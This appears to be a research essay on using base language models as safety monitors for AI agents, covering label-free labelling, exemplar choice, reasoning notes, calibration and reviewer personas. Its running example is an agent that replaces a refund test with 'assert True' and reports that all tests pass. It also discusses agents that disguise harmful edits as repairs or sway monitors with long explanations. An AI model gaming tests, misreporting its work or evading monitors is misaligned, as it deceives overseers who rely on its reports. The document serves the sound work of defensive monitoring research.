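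The sum measures mutual predictability. To compute it, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other items as exemplars, and records the probability of the hidden label. A high total means the labels seem to follow a single rule the model recognises. Simple logical rules determine what counts as a contradiction. For example, response A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The number α sets the relative weight of the two parts.

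One of Wen and colleagues' illustrations resembles the refund case. It has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. The table scores four ways of labelling these claims, with the labels listed in the same order. The probabilities are invented, and α is 50, their starting value.

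| Labels | Probability of each label given the rest | α × predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row follows the ordinary meaning of "harmless". The second reverses it, which is consistent but odd, and the third mixes the two rules, so no label helps to predict the others. The last row gives every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. The formula counts each clashing pair in both orders, so this row is penalised for four contradictions, but with these numbers it still gets the best score. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone leaves many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

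Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. Pick another item and give it the label the model considers most likely, with the labelled items as exemplars.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try each consistent pair of labels for the two items and keep the pair with the best score.
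4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2. The search can pick an item again and correct an earlier label.

Step 4 lets the search recover from a poor start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first iteration and about 2% after 1,000 iterations. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy on truthfulness dropped only moderately.

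### What the labels achieved

With the optimised assistant prompt and no exemplars, the Llama base models had scored 48% on maths, 60% on truthfulness and 50% on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on labels from different sources:

| Task | Dataset labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
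| Truthfulness | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The dataset labels are golden for the first two tasks. For the third, each label came from one human annotator, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. ICM's labels did better than the single-annotator labels on this task, but still scored only 68%. In guessing which blog post a man had written, ICM scored about 80%, roughly the same as golden labels, while human annotators scored 60%.

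The ICM-trained models also beat commercial chat models by a large margin on all three tasks in the table. The comparison is uneven because the base models had trained on about 2,000 items from each task, while the chat models got a zero-shot prompt. The result shows that a base model can become a good specialised judge without human labels, but not that a prompted base model beats a prompted chat model.

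ICM's mistakes seem to be less damaging than random ones. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels, used as exemplars, with equally accurate labels whose errors were scattered at random. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. They suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors also fit that understanding, and a safety team would have a hard time finding them by using the same model to check the labels.

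A version of ICM also labelled 5,000 comparisons for training a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

### Doubts about the results

The truthfulness figure is probably too high. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the contradiction check for that dataset used the reference answers. One question asks for the largest European city that isn't a national capital, and the dataset marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as wrong. The check required these four answers to share a label. A model that knew only that London is a capital could therefore label all four accurately, although the check would also have allowed it to label all four as correct.

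The same researchers couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the official code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On the helpfulness comparisons, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the run had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65%, then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. In real use, nobody could stop the run at its peak accuracy, because identifying the peak requires reference labels. However, one of Wen and colleagues' coauthors replicated the findings with separate code and a different base model (Claude 3.5 Haiku's).

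ICM is also slow. Each step requires a new prediction for every item labelled so far, so the computation grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items with the larger Llama took hours on four high-end chips, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Bootstrapping with a contradiction check recovers most of the benefit, so it is more sensible to try first.

Neither method replaces labels that contain new information. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by roughly 10 points. Their simple label-free methods improved less, usually not at all, and some fell to near chance. The researchers didn't test ICM at that size.

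Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of why labels that fit together should be accurate at all. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x₃, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) + …,

where x is an item and y its label. Each label depends only on earlier ones, while in ICM every label depends on all the others. Bootstrapping approximately maximises this quantity, and ICM maximises a close relative. Qiu and colleagues prove that seeking coherence amounts to preferring simple rules, where a rule is simple if the pretrained model finds it likely. Their guarantee on accuracy is strongest when the model closely approximates the process that produces the true labels.

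For safety reviews, the method therefore depends on how well the base model already understands "unsafe". The proof also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the total. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear how well this assumption holds in practice, and the violations that Falck and colleagues measured suggest it holds only roughly.

### Choosing exemplars for a safety prompt

The balance of verdicts has the clearest experimental support. Prabhumoye and colleagues gave base models from NVIDIA 32 exemplars and asked them to detect several kinds of offensive post. These are the AUROC scores of the largest, with 530 billion parameters:

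| Choice of exemplars | Offensive posts (58% of the test set) | Lewd posts (10% of the test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.758 | 0.518 |
| Random, half of each verdict | 0.765 | 0.733 |
| Most similar to the item, half of each verdict | 0.786 | 0.785 |

Balancing the exemplars across labels mattered far more for the rare category than for the common one, where it had little effect. If one post in ten is lewd, 32 random exemplars contain only about three lewd posts. Unsafe actions in an agent's log are much rarer, so a random selection might contain none.

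*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested that extreme on six small base models, with easy tasks such as telling descriptions of dogs and cats apart. When all eight exemplars were labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dogs right, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B still recognised 42% of the dogs when one of the eight exemplars was labelled "dog", but none when no exemplar was. Calibration left a gap of 40 points. In a small Llama model, the middle layers still favoured the right answer but the upper layers overrode it, which resembles Pecher and colleagues' finding that a poor prompt mainly interferes with expressing a judgement. A prompt with only safe exemplars could therefore make a monitor label almost everything safe. With balanced exemplars, however, the scores need the correction for rarity from the previous section.

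The last row of the table supports using near misses, which are similar items with opposite verdicts. Prabhumoye and colleagues wanted the examples to include biased and harmless posts with similar wording. For the refund edit, the prompt could pair a deleted check, labelled unsafe, with a genuine repair of a faulty test, labelled safe. Nobody seems to have tested such pairs on agent records with a base model, so this is an inference from work on offensive posts.

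Similar exemplars also helped in studies of chat models. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that random exemplars added little, while retrieved ones helped consistently. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) classified political texts and found that random exemplars made results worse in all 12 comparisons. Choosing the nearest exemplars regardless of category worked better than choosing the nearest few from each category, which seems to count against balancing exemplars across categories.

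The reason may be that the nearest exemplars mostly had the right label already. On the two tasks with large gains, taking the most common label among them, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. Relying on those labels is risky for a monitor, because if an agent makes a harmful edit look like a routine repair, the nearest exemplars will be routine repairs labelled "safe". Requiring similar exemplars with both verdicts at least shows the model what distinguishes them.

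A modest number of exemplars seems to work best. In Min and colleagues' tests, performance barely increased beyond eight. On reports of political violence, Mishra and colleagues' smaller chat model had an average F1 across categories of 0.548 without exemplars, 0.744 with three and 0.774 with 20. But *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that exemplars improved toxicity detection in only one of four chat models, GPT-4o, which needed at least three. Collecting exemplars needn't take long, since Prabhumoye and colleagues lost less than 2% of AUROC when they cut the pool of labelled posts from 35,000 to 100. Starting with 16 to 32 exemplars is therefore reasonable, though that range comes from other tasks.

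A team should also try several selections of examples before trusting one. *SMARTER* (2025) reports that the same OpenAI chat model, given 16-shot prompts for sorting implicit hate speech into categories, had F1 scores from 0.29 to 0.51 depending on the random seed.

Zhao and colleagues showed that the order of exemplars can strongly affect a model's answers, but there is no test of this on safety verdicts. An easy precaution is to mix the verdicts, so that the unsafe exemplars don't all come last, and to check whether the score changes when the order does.

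A written policy can't be relied on to correct bad exemplars. Mishra and colleagues tested this by exchanging the definitions of categories, the labels of exemplars, or both. With no exemplars and every definition moved to a different label, a small Mistral chat model followed the new definitions only 3% to 13% of the time. With exemplars, they exchanged just "assassination" and "terrorism" in the reports of political violence:

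| Definitions | Exemplar labels | Rule used for scoring | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.774 |
| Original | Exchanged | Original | 0.455 |
| Exchanged | Original | Exchanged | 0.370 |
| Exchanged | Exchanged | Exchanged | 0.739 |

The model could apply the new rule almost as well as the old one, but only when the definitions and the exemplars agreed. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so it will probably depend on the exemplars at least as much, although nobody has run this test on one. A team that decides to let agents repair faulty tests should therefore relabel its old exemplars when it rewrites the policy.

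## Does it help if the simulated reviewer reasons before the verdict?

The exemplars in the previous section went straight from the item to the verdict. If they include a few lines of reviewer's notes between the two, a base model that continues the pattern will write notes on the new item before giving a verdict. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, often makes verdicts more accurate, but it also pushes scores towards 0 and 1, which can make it harder to catch unsafe items without many false alarms.

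### The refund case with notes

A prompt with notes might look like this:

```
Change: deleted the login test after it failed twice.
Report: "Login problem resolved."
Notes: The change removes a failing check and repairs nothing. The
report calls the problem resolved.
Unsafe change (Yes/No): Yes

Change: corrected the expected tax in a test from 20 to 21.
Report: "The test used last year's rate. I updated it."
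Notes: The test still checks the tax. The report mentions the edit and
gives a reason for it.
Unsafe change (Yes/No): No

Change: replaced assert refund_total(order) == 40 with assert True.
Report: "All tests now pass."
Notes:
```

The model might continue: "The new line passes whatever the function does. No other test covers refunds, and the report doesn't mention the edit."

The exemplars show the model how long the notes should be and what they should discuss. The two sets of notes should be similar in length and tone, or the model may learn that long notes lead to "Yes". The monitor also needs a rule for ending the notes, such as stopping at a line break followed by "Unsafe change" or "Change:", or after 150 tokens. The program then adds the closing line "Unsafe change (Yes/No):" itself and reads the probabilities of " Yes" and " No", as it would for a direct verdict. *Reasoning's Razor*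 (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with instructed models. When the reasoning was complete, the researchers appended the start of a classification field and compared the probabilities of the permitted labels.

### How the notes go wrong

After a sentence or two of review, the model may drift into another genre, such as a comment thread, a tutorial or a joke. The model then treats its own sentences as evidence about the author, so one flippant remark makes another more likely. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a related problem when they asked a post-trained model to criticise its own replies and then revise them. It sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, or the reverse. They dealt with this by adding worked examples in a uniform format.

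The notes can also contain invented facts. In the refund case, the notes claim that no other test covers refunds, but that claim appears nowhere in the record. Human reviewers open other files and run the code, so their notes include facts from outside the change, and a good imitation will include similar claims. The model has done neither, but it bases its verdict on the invented claim as if it were true. In an example from *Constitutional AI* about a request for shoplifting advice, the model's second revision called stealing "unethical and illegal", but its next critique complained that the reply should have pointed out that theft is illegal. Exemplars whose notes quote the item make such errors easier to catch, since a program can check that the quoted words occur in it.

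Finally, the model may keep listing considerations until it hits the token limit, without reaching a verdict. The program then adds the closing line to an unfinished argument, and the score reflects whichever side the model was discussing when it stopped. A monitor should record how often this happens, and could use the direct score for those items.

### Anthropic's experiments in 2022

*Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic trained a chat assistant to be harmless using a model's judgements instead of human labels for harm. The team first tested whether language models could judge well enough. In each of 438 comparisons, the model read a conversation and chose the more helpful, honest and harmless of two possible assistant replies. 221 of the comparisons came from earlier work, and models already got well over 90% of those right. The team wrote 217 harder ones, which mostly tested subtle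 kinds of harm. In some of these, the worse reply was harmless but evasive.

The prompt posed each comparison as a multiple-choice question with options A and B. Reasoning before the answer significantly improved the accuracy of the larger language models, and averaging the probabilities from five sampled chains of thought improved it slightly more. For comparison, the team also tested preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels to score replies. Based on the trend, the team expected language models with more than 52 billion parameters to compete with these preference models.

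It is unclear whether the results with reasoning came from a base model. The chart's caption describes the multiple-choice judges as pretrained models, which would make them base models, but according to the main text, the judge was either a pretrained model or one post-trained to be helpful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reasoning helps a language model compare replies, but weaker evidence that it helps a base model do so.

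An appendix describes a test closer to a monitor's job, in which the model read 254 conversations and decided whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically. Reasoning and exemplars both significantly improved accuracy over zero-shot prompting. The user was usually trying to provoke harm, so the model had to judge the assistant's conduct separately from the user's. But the test included only conversations to which two people had both given the lowest harm rating or both given the highest, so it left out the borderline cases where a monitor would benefit most from help.

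The team then produced training labels for 182,831 comparisons. For labels without reasoning, they used a base model. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and using them directly worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. For labels with reasoning, the team switched to the helpful post-trained model because it typically wrote better chains of thought. They rewrote the prompt as a conversation, added several hand-written examples and began the model's reply with "Let's think step-by-step".

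The simulated reviewer usually named the better option outright in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Assistants trained on these probabilities learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more, so the team used the narrower range. The assistant trained on labels with reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct labels.

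This fix suits training data because it preserves which reply was judged better but gives that judgement less influence on training. It would work poorly for a monitor because scores of 0.65 and 0.98 would both become 0.60, and nobody could tell which item to check first.

### Can a base model write useful reasoning?

Anthropic's switch to a post-trained model suggests that base models reasoned poorly in 2022. Newer work on maths problems suggests that base models have much of the ability to reason but don't use it reliably. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine base models with versions trained to reason at length. They identified recurring kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking, and found a vector for each that produced the step when added to the base model's internal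 activations. The base model then wrote the solution, while the trained model's activations determined which vector to add and when.

When the trained model had learned by reinforcement, this recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy between the two models while altering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. It recovered only 11% when the trained model had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to teach a model when to use steps it already has. Exemplars with notes might supply some of that timing, though probably not all of it, for instance if the reviewer in them always quotes the change first, then asks what it still checks, then compares it with the report.

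Better sampling can also help. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew whole texts in proportion to p(text)^α, where p is the base model's own probability and α is greater than 1. With an α of 2, a text that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. The common practice is to sharpen each word choice separately, which can favour a different text. Suppose the notes on the refund edit begin with "Fixes" with probability 0.6, spread evenly over ten possible endings, or with "Removes" with probability 0.4 and only one possible ending. Squaring the probabilities of the first word favours "Fixes" (0.36 to 0.16), but squaring the probabilities of the complete notes favours "Removes" (0.4² = 0.16 to 10 × 0.06² = 0.036).

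No program can list every possible text, so the method starts with one text and repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards. Whether it always or only sometimes keeps a new version depends on how probable that version is relative to the old one. With no further training, this nearly matched reinforcement learning on maths and sometimes beat it on other tasks, including programming. Those tasks are scored on correctness, and correct solutions are often likely ones. In a safety review, the most likely notes may just be the most common kind. If most reviews in the training data approve the change, this sampling could make the simulated reviewer approve even more often.

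### Why the scores become extreme

A direct verdict averages over the different things a reviewer might have noticed. In an earlier example, the refund edit got a direct score of 0.30 because some reviewers would object and others wouldn't. If the reviewer first writes notes saying that the new line passes no matter what the function does, few reviewers would go on to write "No", and the score may jump to 0.97. If the notes say instead that the edit gets the build working again, the score might drop to 0.04. The verdict token then depends mostly on which side the notes took, and the uncertainty has moved to which notes the model writes.

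To recover that uncertainty, the monitor has to sample several sets of notes. If n stands for the notes, the score is

p(unsafe | item) = Σ_n p(n | item) × p(unsafe | n, item),

which the monitor estimates by sampling notes several times and averaging the scores that follow. Suppose five sets of notes on the refund edit lead to scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.04, 0.98 and 0.92. The average is

(0.97 + 0.95 + 0.04 + 0.98 + 0.92) / 5 = 0.77.

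Four of the five scores indicate that the edit is almost certainly unsafe, and the fifth indicates that it is almost certainly safe. A single sample would not have revealed this disagreement. But five samples give only a rough estimate of the average score, with a standard error here of about 0.18. If every score is close to 0 or 1, the average will be close to one of six values (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on), so many items will be almost tied.

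*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured this narrowing in chat models that rated responses on a nine-point scale. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, after the scale was converted to run from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings also narrowed with reasoning.

Averaging doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* sampled 50 responses to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. When base models reasoned before answering maths problems, they became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. So although a single chain of thought can make a model look overconfident, averaging over many can make it look underconfident.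 If safety notes behave like maths solutions, the average of 0.77 may be too low.

This fits the paper's account of calibration, which requires the model to estimate its confidence in advance. A model can usually do this for "What is the capital of France?", but not for a long calculation. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on for each model to predict the spread of its final answers from the question alone. The models for which this worked well were also better calibrated. Notes on an agent's work could resemble either case, since a reviewer's view of `assert True` is easy to predict but the outcome of tracing a payment through six functions isn't. A developer with labelled items can fit a logistic curve to the averaged scores, as with direct scores.

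### Judges with and without reasoning

Recent studies disagree about whether reasoning makes a judge better, and most of them use chat models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports the result most favourable to reasoning. It tested small Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and used less than twice as much computation. Adding exemplars instead brought modest gains and used more than eight times as much computation.

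Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench, along with a second benchmark, but found that reasoning often made the judge less accurate. When they took the average of the judge's score distribution, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. On the safety questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 80.8% of the time without reasoning and 73.0% with it when it scored each response separately, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. Reasoning did help the smaller models when they had to name the better of two responses. The two studies' results may differ because the Qwen models were trained in long reasoning, whereas Wang and colleagues asked ordinary chat models for a brief explanation. They also used only one explanation per judgement, so they didn't test whether averaging over several would recover the lost information.

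Reasoning also affects how consistent a judge is. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 13 chat models compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer both times. Removing the reasoning made ten of the 13 judges less consistent when the answers came from models of very different ability. When the answers all came from one strong model, which made them harder to tell apart, seven judges became less consistent and six became more consistent. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 57%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell by 25%. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but in this study the less consistent judges also tended to make more errors.

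Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were changing their criteria from one pair to the next. They had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16%. A developer could apply this idea to a base-model monitor by putting one fixed checklist in the document frame, so that the notes on every item cover the same questions.

### Reasoning and false alarms

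Chegini and colleagues ran the test most relevant to a monitor. They compared direct verdicts with verdicts given after reasoning, both on whether requests and responses were safe and on whether answers were faithful to a source text. Reasoning generally raised accuracy and AUROC, but direct verdicts did better when false alarms were limited to 1% of safe items. The table shows the share of unsafe items the models caught at that limit, averaged over the safety datasets.

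| Model and type of score | Direct verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for safety, token probability | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| QwQ-32B, confidence stated as a number | 10.0% | 15.5% |

In the earlier log of 10,000 actions, ten of them unsafe, a 1% false positive rate means about 100 false alarms. At that rate, the fine-tuned Llama would catch four of the ten unsafe actions when it gives its verdict directly, but only one or two when it reasons first. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 77% of unsafe items but also flagged 15% of safe ones, which would mean about 1,500 false alarms in that log.

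The cause was that most scores after reasoning were extreme (below 0.1 or above 0.9), including many of the wrong ones. A threshold high enough to exclude a safe item with a score of 0.99 also excludes many unsafe items. To see how the scores became extreme, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after every token and read the score. For one safe request, the probability of "unsafe" rose steadily from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. On average, false alarms showed the same steady climb.

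The size of the effect may depend on training. The researchers report that fine-tuning Llama on examples of safety reasoning raised the share it caught directly by 8.2% and lowered the share it caught after reasoning by 15.7%. If those are percentage points, the original model caught about 32% directly and 30% after reasoning, which is almost no gap. A base model without such training might lose less from reasoning than the table suggests. This still needs testing with document frames, because the experiments used instructions.

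Two remedies helped. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its catch rate after reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset, though direct verdicts still did better overall. Averaging the direct and reasoned scores worked better in the tests of faithfulness to a source. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of unfaithful answers directly, 70.6% after reasoning and 79.2% with the average. These results show that reasoning can help even at a 1% false positive rate, provided it rarely leads the model to flag an answer wrongly.

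### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A simulated reviewer's notes are faithful if they give the reasons that determined the verdict. But a base model predicts what a reviewer would write, and human reviewers often justify a decision after making it. The model might therefore write about a missing check when a careless comment such as "lol ship it" determined the verdict.

*Constitutional AI* provides indirect evidence that stated reasons can be unnecessary. The largest model's critiques of its own replies were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revisions were, so they seem able to correct harmful replies without written reasons. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but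 inaccurate critiques can't do that well.

The experiment that cut off the reasoning gives a different picture, because there the score changed as the text grew. Notes can therefore influence a verdict without being a full or accurate account of it. A developer can test a monitor's notes in several ways:

- Keep the notes but restore the original assertion in the item. If the score stays at 0.97, the verdict depends on the notes and the model is ignoring the evidence.
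- Keep the item but replace the notes with ones that argue for approval. If the score barely moves, the notes have little influence.
- Remove "lol ship it" from the item and sample new notes many times. If the average score changes although the notes never mentioned the comment, they were leaving out a real cause.

Notes that pass all three tests may still be wrong about the code, so they are most useful as a list of claims for a person to check.

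Reasoning supplied by the agent is more dangerous than the monitor's own. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged another model's answers, shown with and without a chain of reasoning. On one dataset, it accepted 63.8% of the answers without the reasoning and 93.6% with it, although only about 36% were correct. Its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. If an agent's log contains a long explanation of why `assert True` is a sensible repair, a monitor should first score the edit without that explanation.

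### When to ask for the verdict directly

A direct verdict is the better default when false alarms must be rare, or when the evidence is obvious, as with an insult or a deleted test. It also takes far less compute, because it needs only a single prediction per item, while writing five sets of 100-token notes means generating 500 tokens.

Notes are more likely to be worth the extra compute when the verdict depends on several steps, such as following a value through a program or comparing a long report with what the agent did. To limit that compute, a monitor could score all 10,000 actions directly and write notes only for the 200 most suspicious, but the notes couldn't help catch an unsafe action that the direct score had ranked 201st. Before relying on notes, the developer should compare both methods on labelled items at the false positive rate the team can tolerate, because accuracy or AUROC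 may improve even if the monitor catches fewer unsafe items at that rate.

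## How much does the verdict depend on who the reviewer is supposed to be?

The reviewer in the transcript format had a name, R. Osei, but no stated job or temperament. The prompt could describe Osei as a security auditor with twenty years' experience, a relaxed team lead or an automated monitor. Experiments on related tasks suggest that such a persona often changes how many items a model flags, but seldom makes the model much better at telling good items from bad ones.

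### Four things a persona can change

The first is which knowledge the model uses. A payments specialist might point out that a refund function without a working test can pay out wrong amounts for weeks before anyone notices. To predict that specialist's review, the model has to use what it has learned about payments, though the persona can't add knowledge the model lacks.

A persona can also change the threshold for rejection. Two reviewers may agree on which of ten edits are worst but disagree about how many to reject.

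The choice of reviewer can also change the words used to give the verdict. A startup engineer might approve an edit with "LGTM" (looks good to me), and the maintainer of an old open-source project might reject one with "NAK". If the monitor uses only the probabilities of " Yes" and " No", these personas shift probability to words it doesn't measure. Ending the document with a line such as "Unsafe change (Yes/No):" should prevent most of this shift.

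Finally, the verdict may depend on the reviewer's loyalties. Marks and colleagues show the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the model's completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that can keep track of David's interests can presumably do the same for a reviewer whose bonus depends on shipping the refund code this week.

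### Stricter is not the same as better

The seven items from the opening section show why a test of personas needs two measures. In this invented example, a strict persona adds 1 to the log-odds of every score, while a better-informed persona changes only the two scores that were in the wrong order.

| Reviewer | Scores of unsafe items | Scores of safe items | Flagged above 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
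| Default | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 of 7 | 0.92 |
| Strict | 0.96, 0.86, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.54, 0.40, 0.23 | 5 of 7 | 0.92 |
| Better informed | 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 of 7 | 1.00 |

The strict reviewer catches all three unsafe items, so a test that used only unsafe items would show the detection rate rising from 67% to 100%. But the developer could get the same flags by keeping the default reviewer and lowering the threshold to 0.27. The better-informed reviewer is a real improvement, but it flags the same number of items as the default one, so the flag rate alone wouldn't show it.

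Something close to the strict case happened when Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave chat models political personas in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They had each model answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 characters and picked 400 with extreme views. Using these personas, the models then judged whether 10,000 statements were hate speech. The table compares two groups of personas for Llama 3.1 70B.

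| Personas | Flagged | Accuracy | Hate speech caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 31.5% | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Libertarian left | 36.7% | 77.9% | 83.5% |

The persona barely changed accuracy, but the share of hate speech caught rose by ten points, and the published precision figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 20% to 24%. The persona may have lowered the threshold while leaving the ranking the same, or it may have slightly improved the ranking. We would need the AUROC to tell which.

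The same study tested personas on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and were all labelled hateful. The personas tended to defend their own side and play down harm to their opponents. Those with similar politics also agreed with each other more than with the rest, and this effect was stronger in larger models. A more capable model may therefore imitate a reviewer's partisanship more faithfully.

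The reviewer's personality also affects the verdict, at least for hate speech. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that a chat model's labels varied with the Myers-Briggs personality type it was given. Strictness also depends on the underlying model. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS labelled more than half of the merely offensive posts as hate speech under almost every persona, while Qwen3 did so least often of the models tested.

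### The case that personas matter in base models

Under what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, post-training refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate. They compare the language model to an author who learns from post-training what one character, the Assistant, is like. If this is right, whoever writes a base model's document frame chooses which character makes the safety judgement.

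Some of the evidence comes from how training generalises. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests have later expressed a wish to harm people. This mostly doesn't happen when the training prompts ask for insecure code. The code is nearly the same in both cases, but the first kind of example suggests a malicious author and the second an obedient one.

Studies of models' internal activations are more relevant to base models. Marks and colleagues cite one that found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The direction also exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. A base model may therefore already represent roughly the sort of person a safety team would want as a reviewer.

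Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They warn that current methods may be better at finding representations carried over from pre-training than ones learned later, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is. They also note that when a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know the right answer. A simulated reviewer's mistakes have the same two possible causes, and changing the persona can correct only the intended ones.

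Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to recognise them as a group. Their main experiments used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. A simple classifier given only the model's activations on the question could also predict whether the answer would be truthful, though only with an F1 of about 65%.

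In their other experiment, which is closer to a base model, they trained small models from scratch to predict equations written by invented authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 (addition) for authors who were right about the operator and 1 (subtraction) for authors who were wrong. When some authors were reliable on every operator and others on none, the models extended an author's habits to an operator they had never seen that author use. When each author was right about a different set of operators, there was no clear pattern.

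The models also seemed to compute both answers before outputting one. Whichever author was named, classifiers could recover the true answer from the activations 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96%, compared with less than 50% for an unrelated operator's answer. If large models judge code in a similar way, naming a careful reviewer could make them output a judgement they have already computed. This would work only if careful reviewers are recognisable as a group and are right about many kinds of edit. Joshi and colleagues caution that the features a group shares may be superficial.

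### Professor Smith and other prompts for GPT-3

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this directly on a large base model, with a less encouraging result. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception, and put them to the largest GPT-3 under several prompts. One prompt introduced a Professor Smith, who had instructions to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Another began with three answers from a conspiracy theorist.

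| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions and answers | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Blog post by "Alex9137" | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The professor prompt's large gain in true answers came mostly from the model declining to answer, which counted as true. On answers that were both true and informative, it did no better than the anonymous blogger prompt. The prompt therefore made the simulated professor more cautious but little more knowledgeable. The conspiracy theorist prompt made the answers noticeably worse. It may be easier to worsen a base model's answers by simulating an unreliable author than to improve them by simulating an eminent one.

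### Naming a reviewer and showing one

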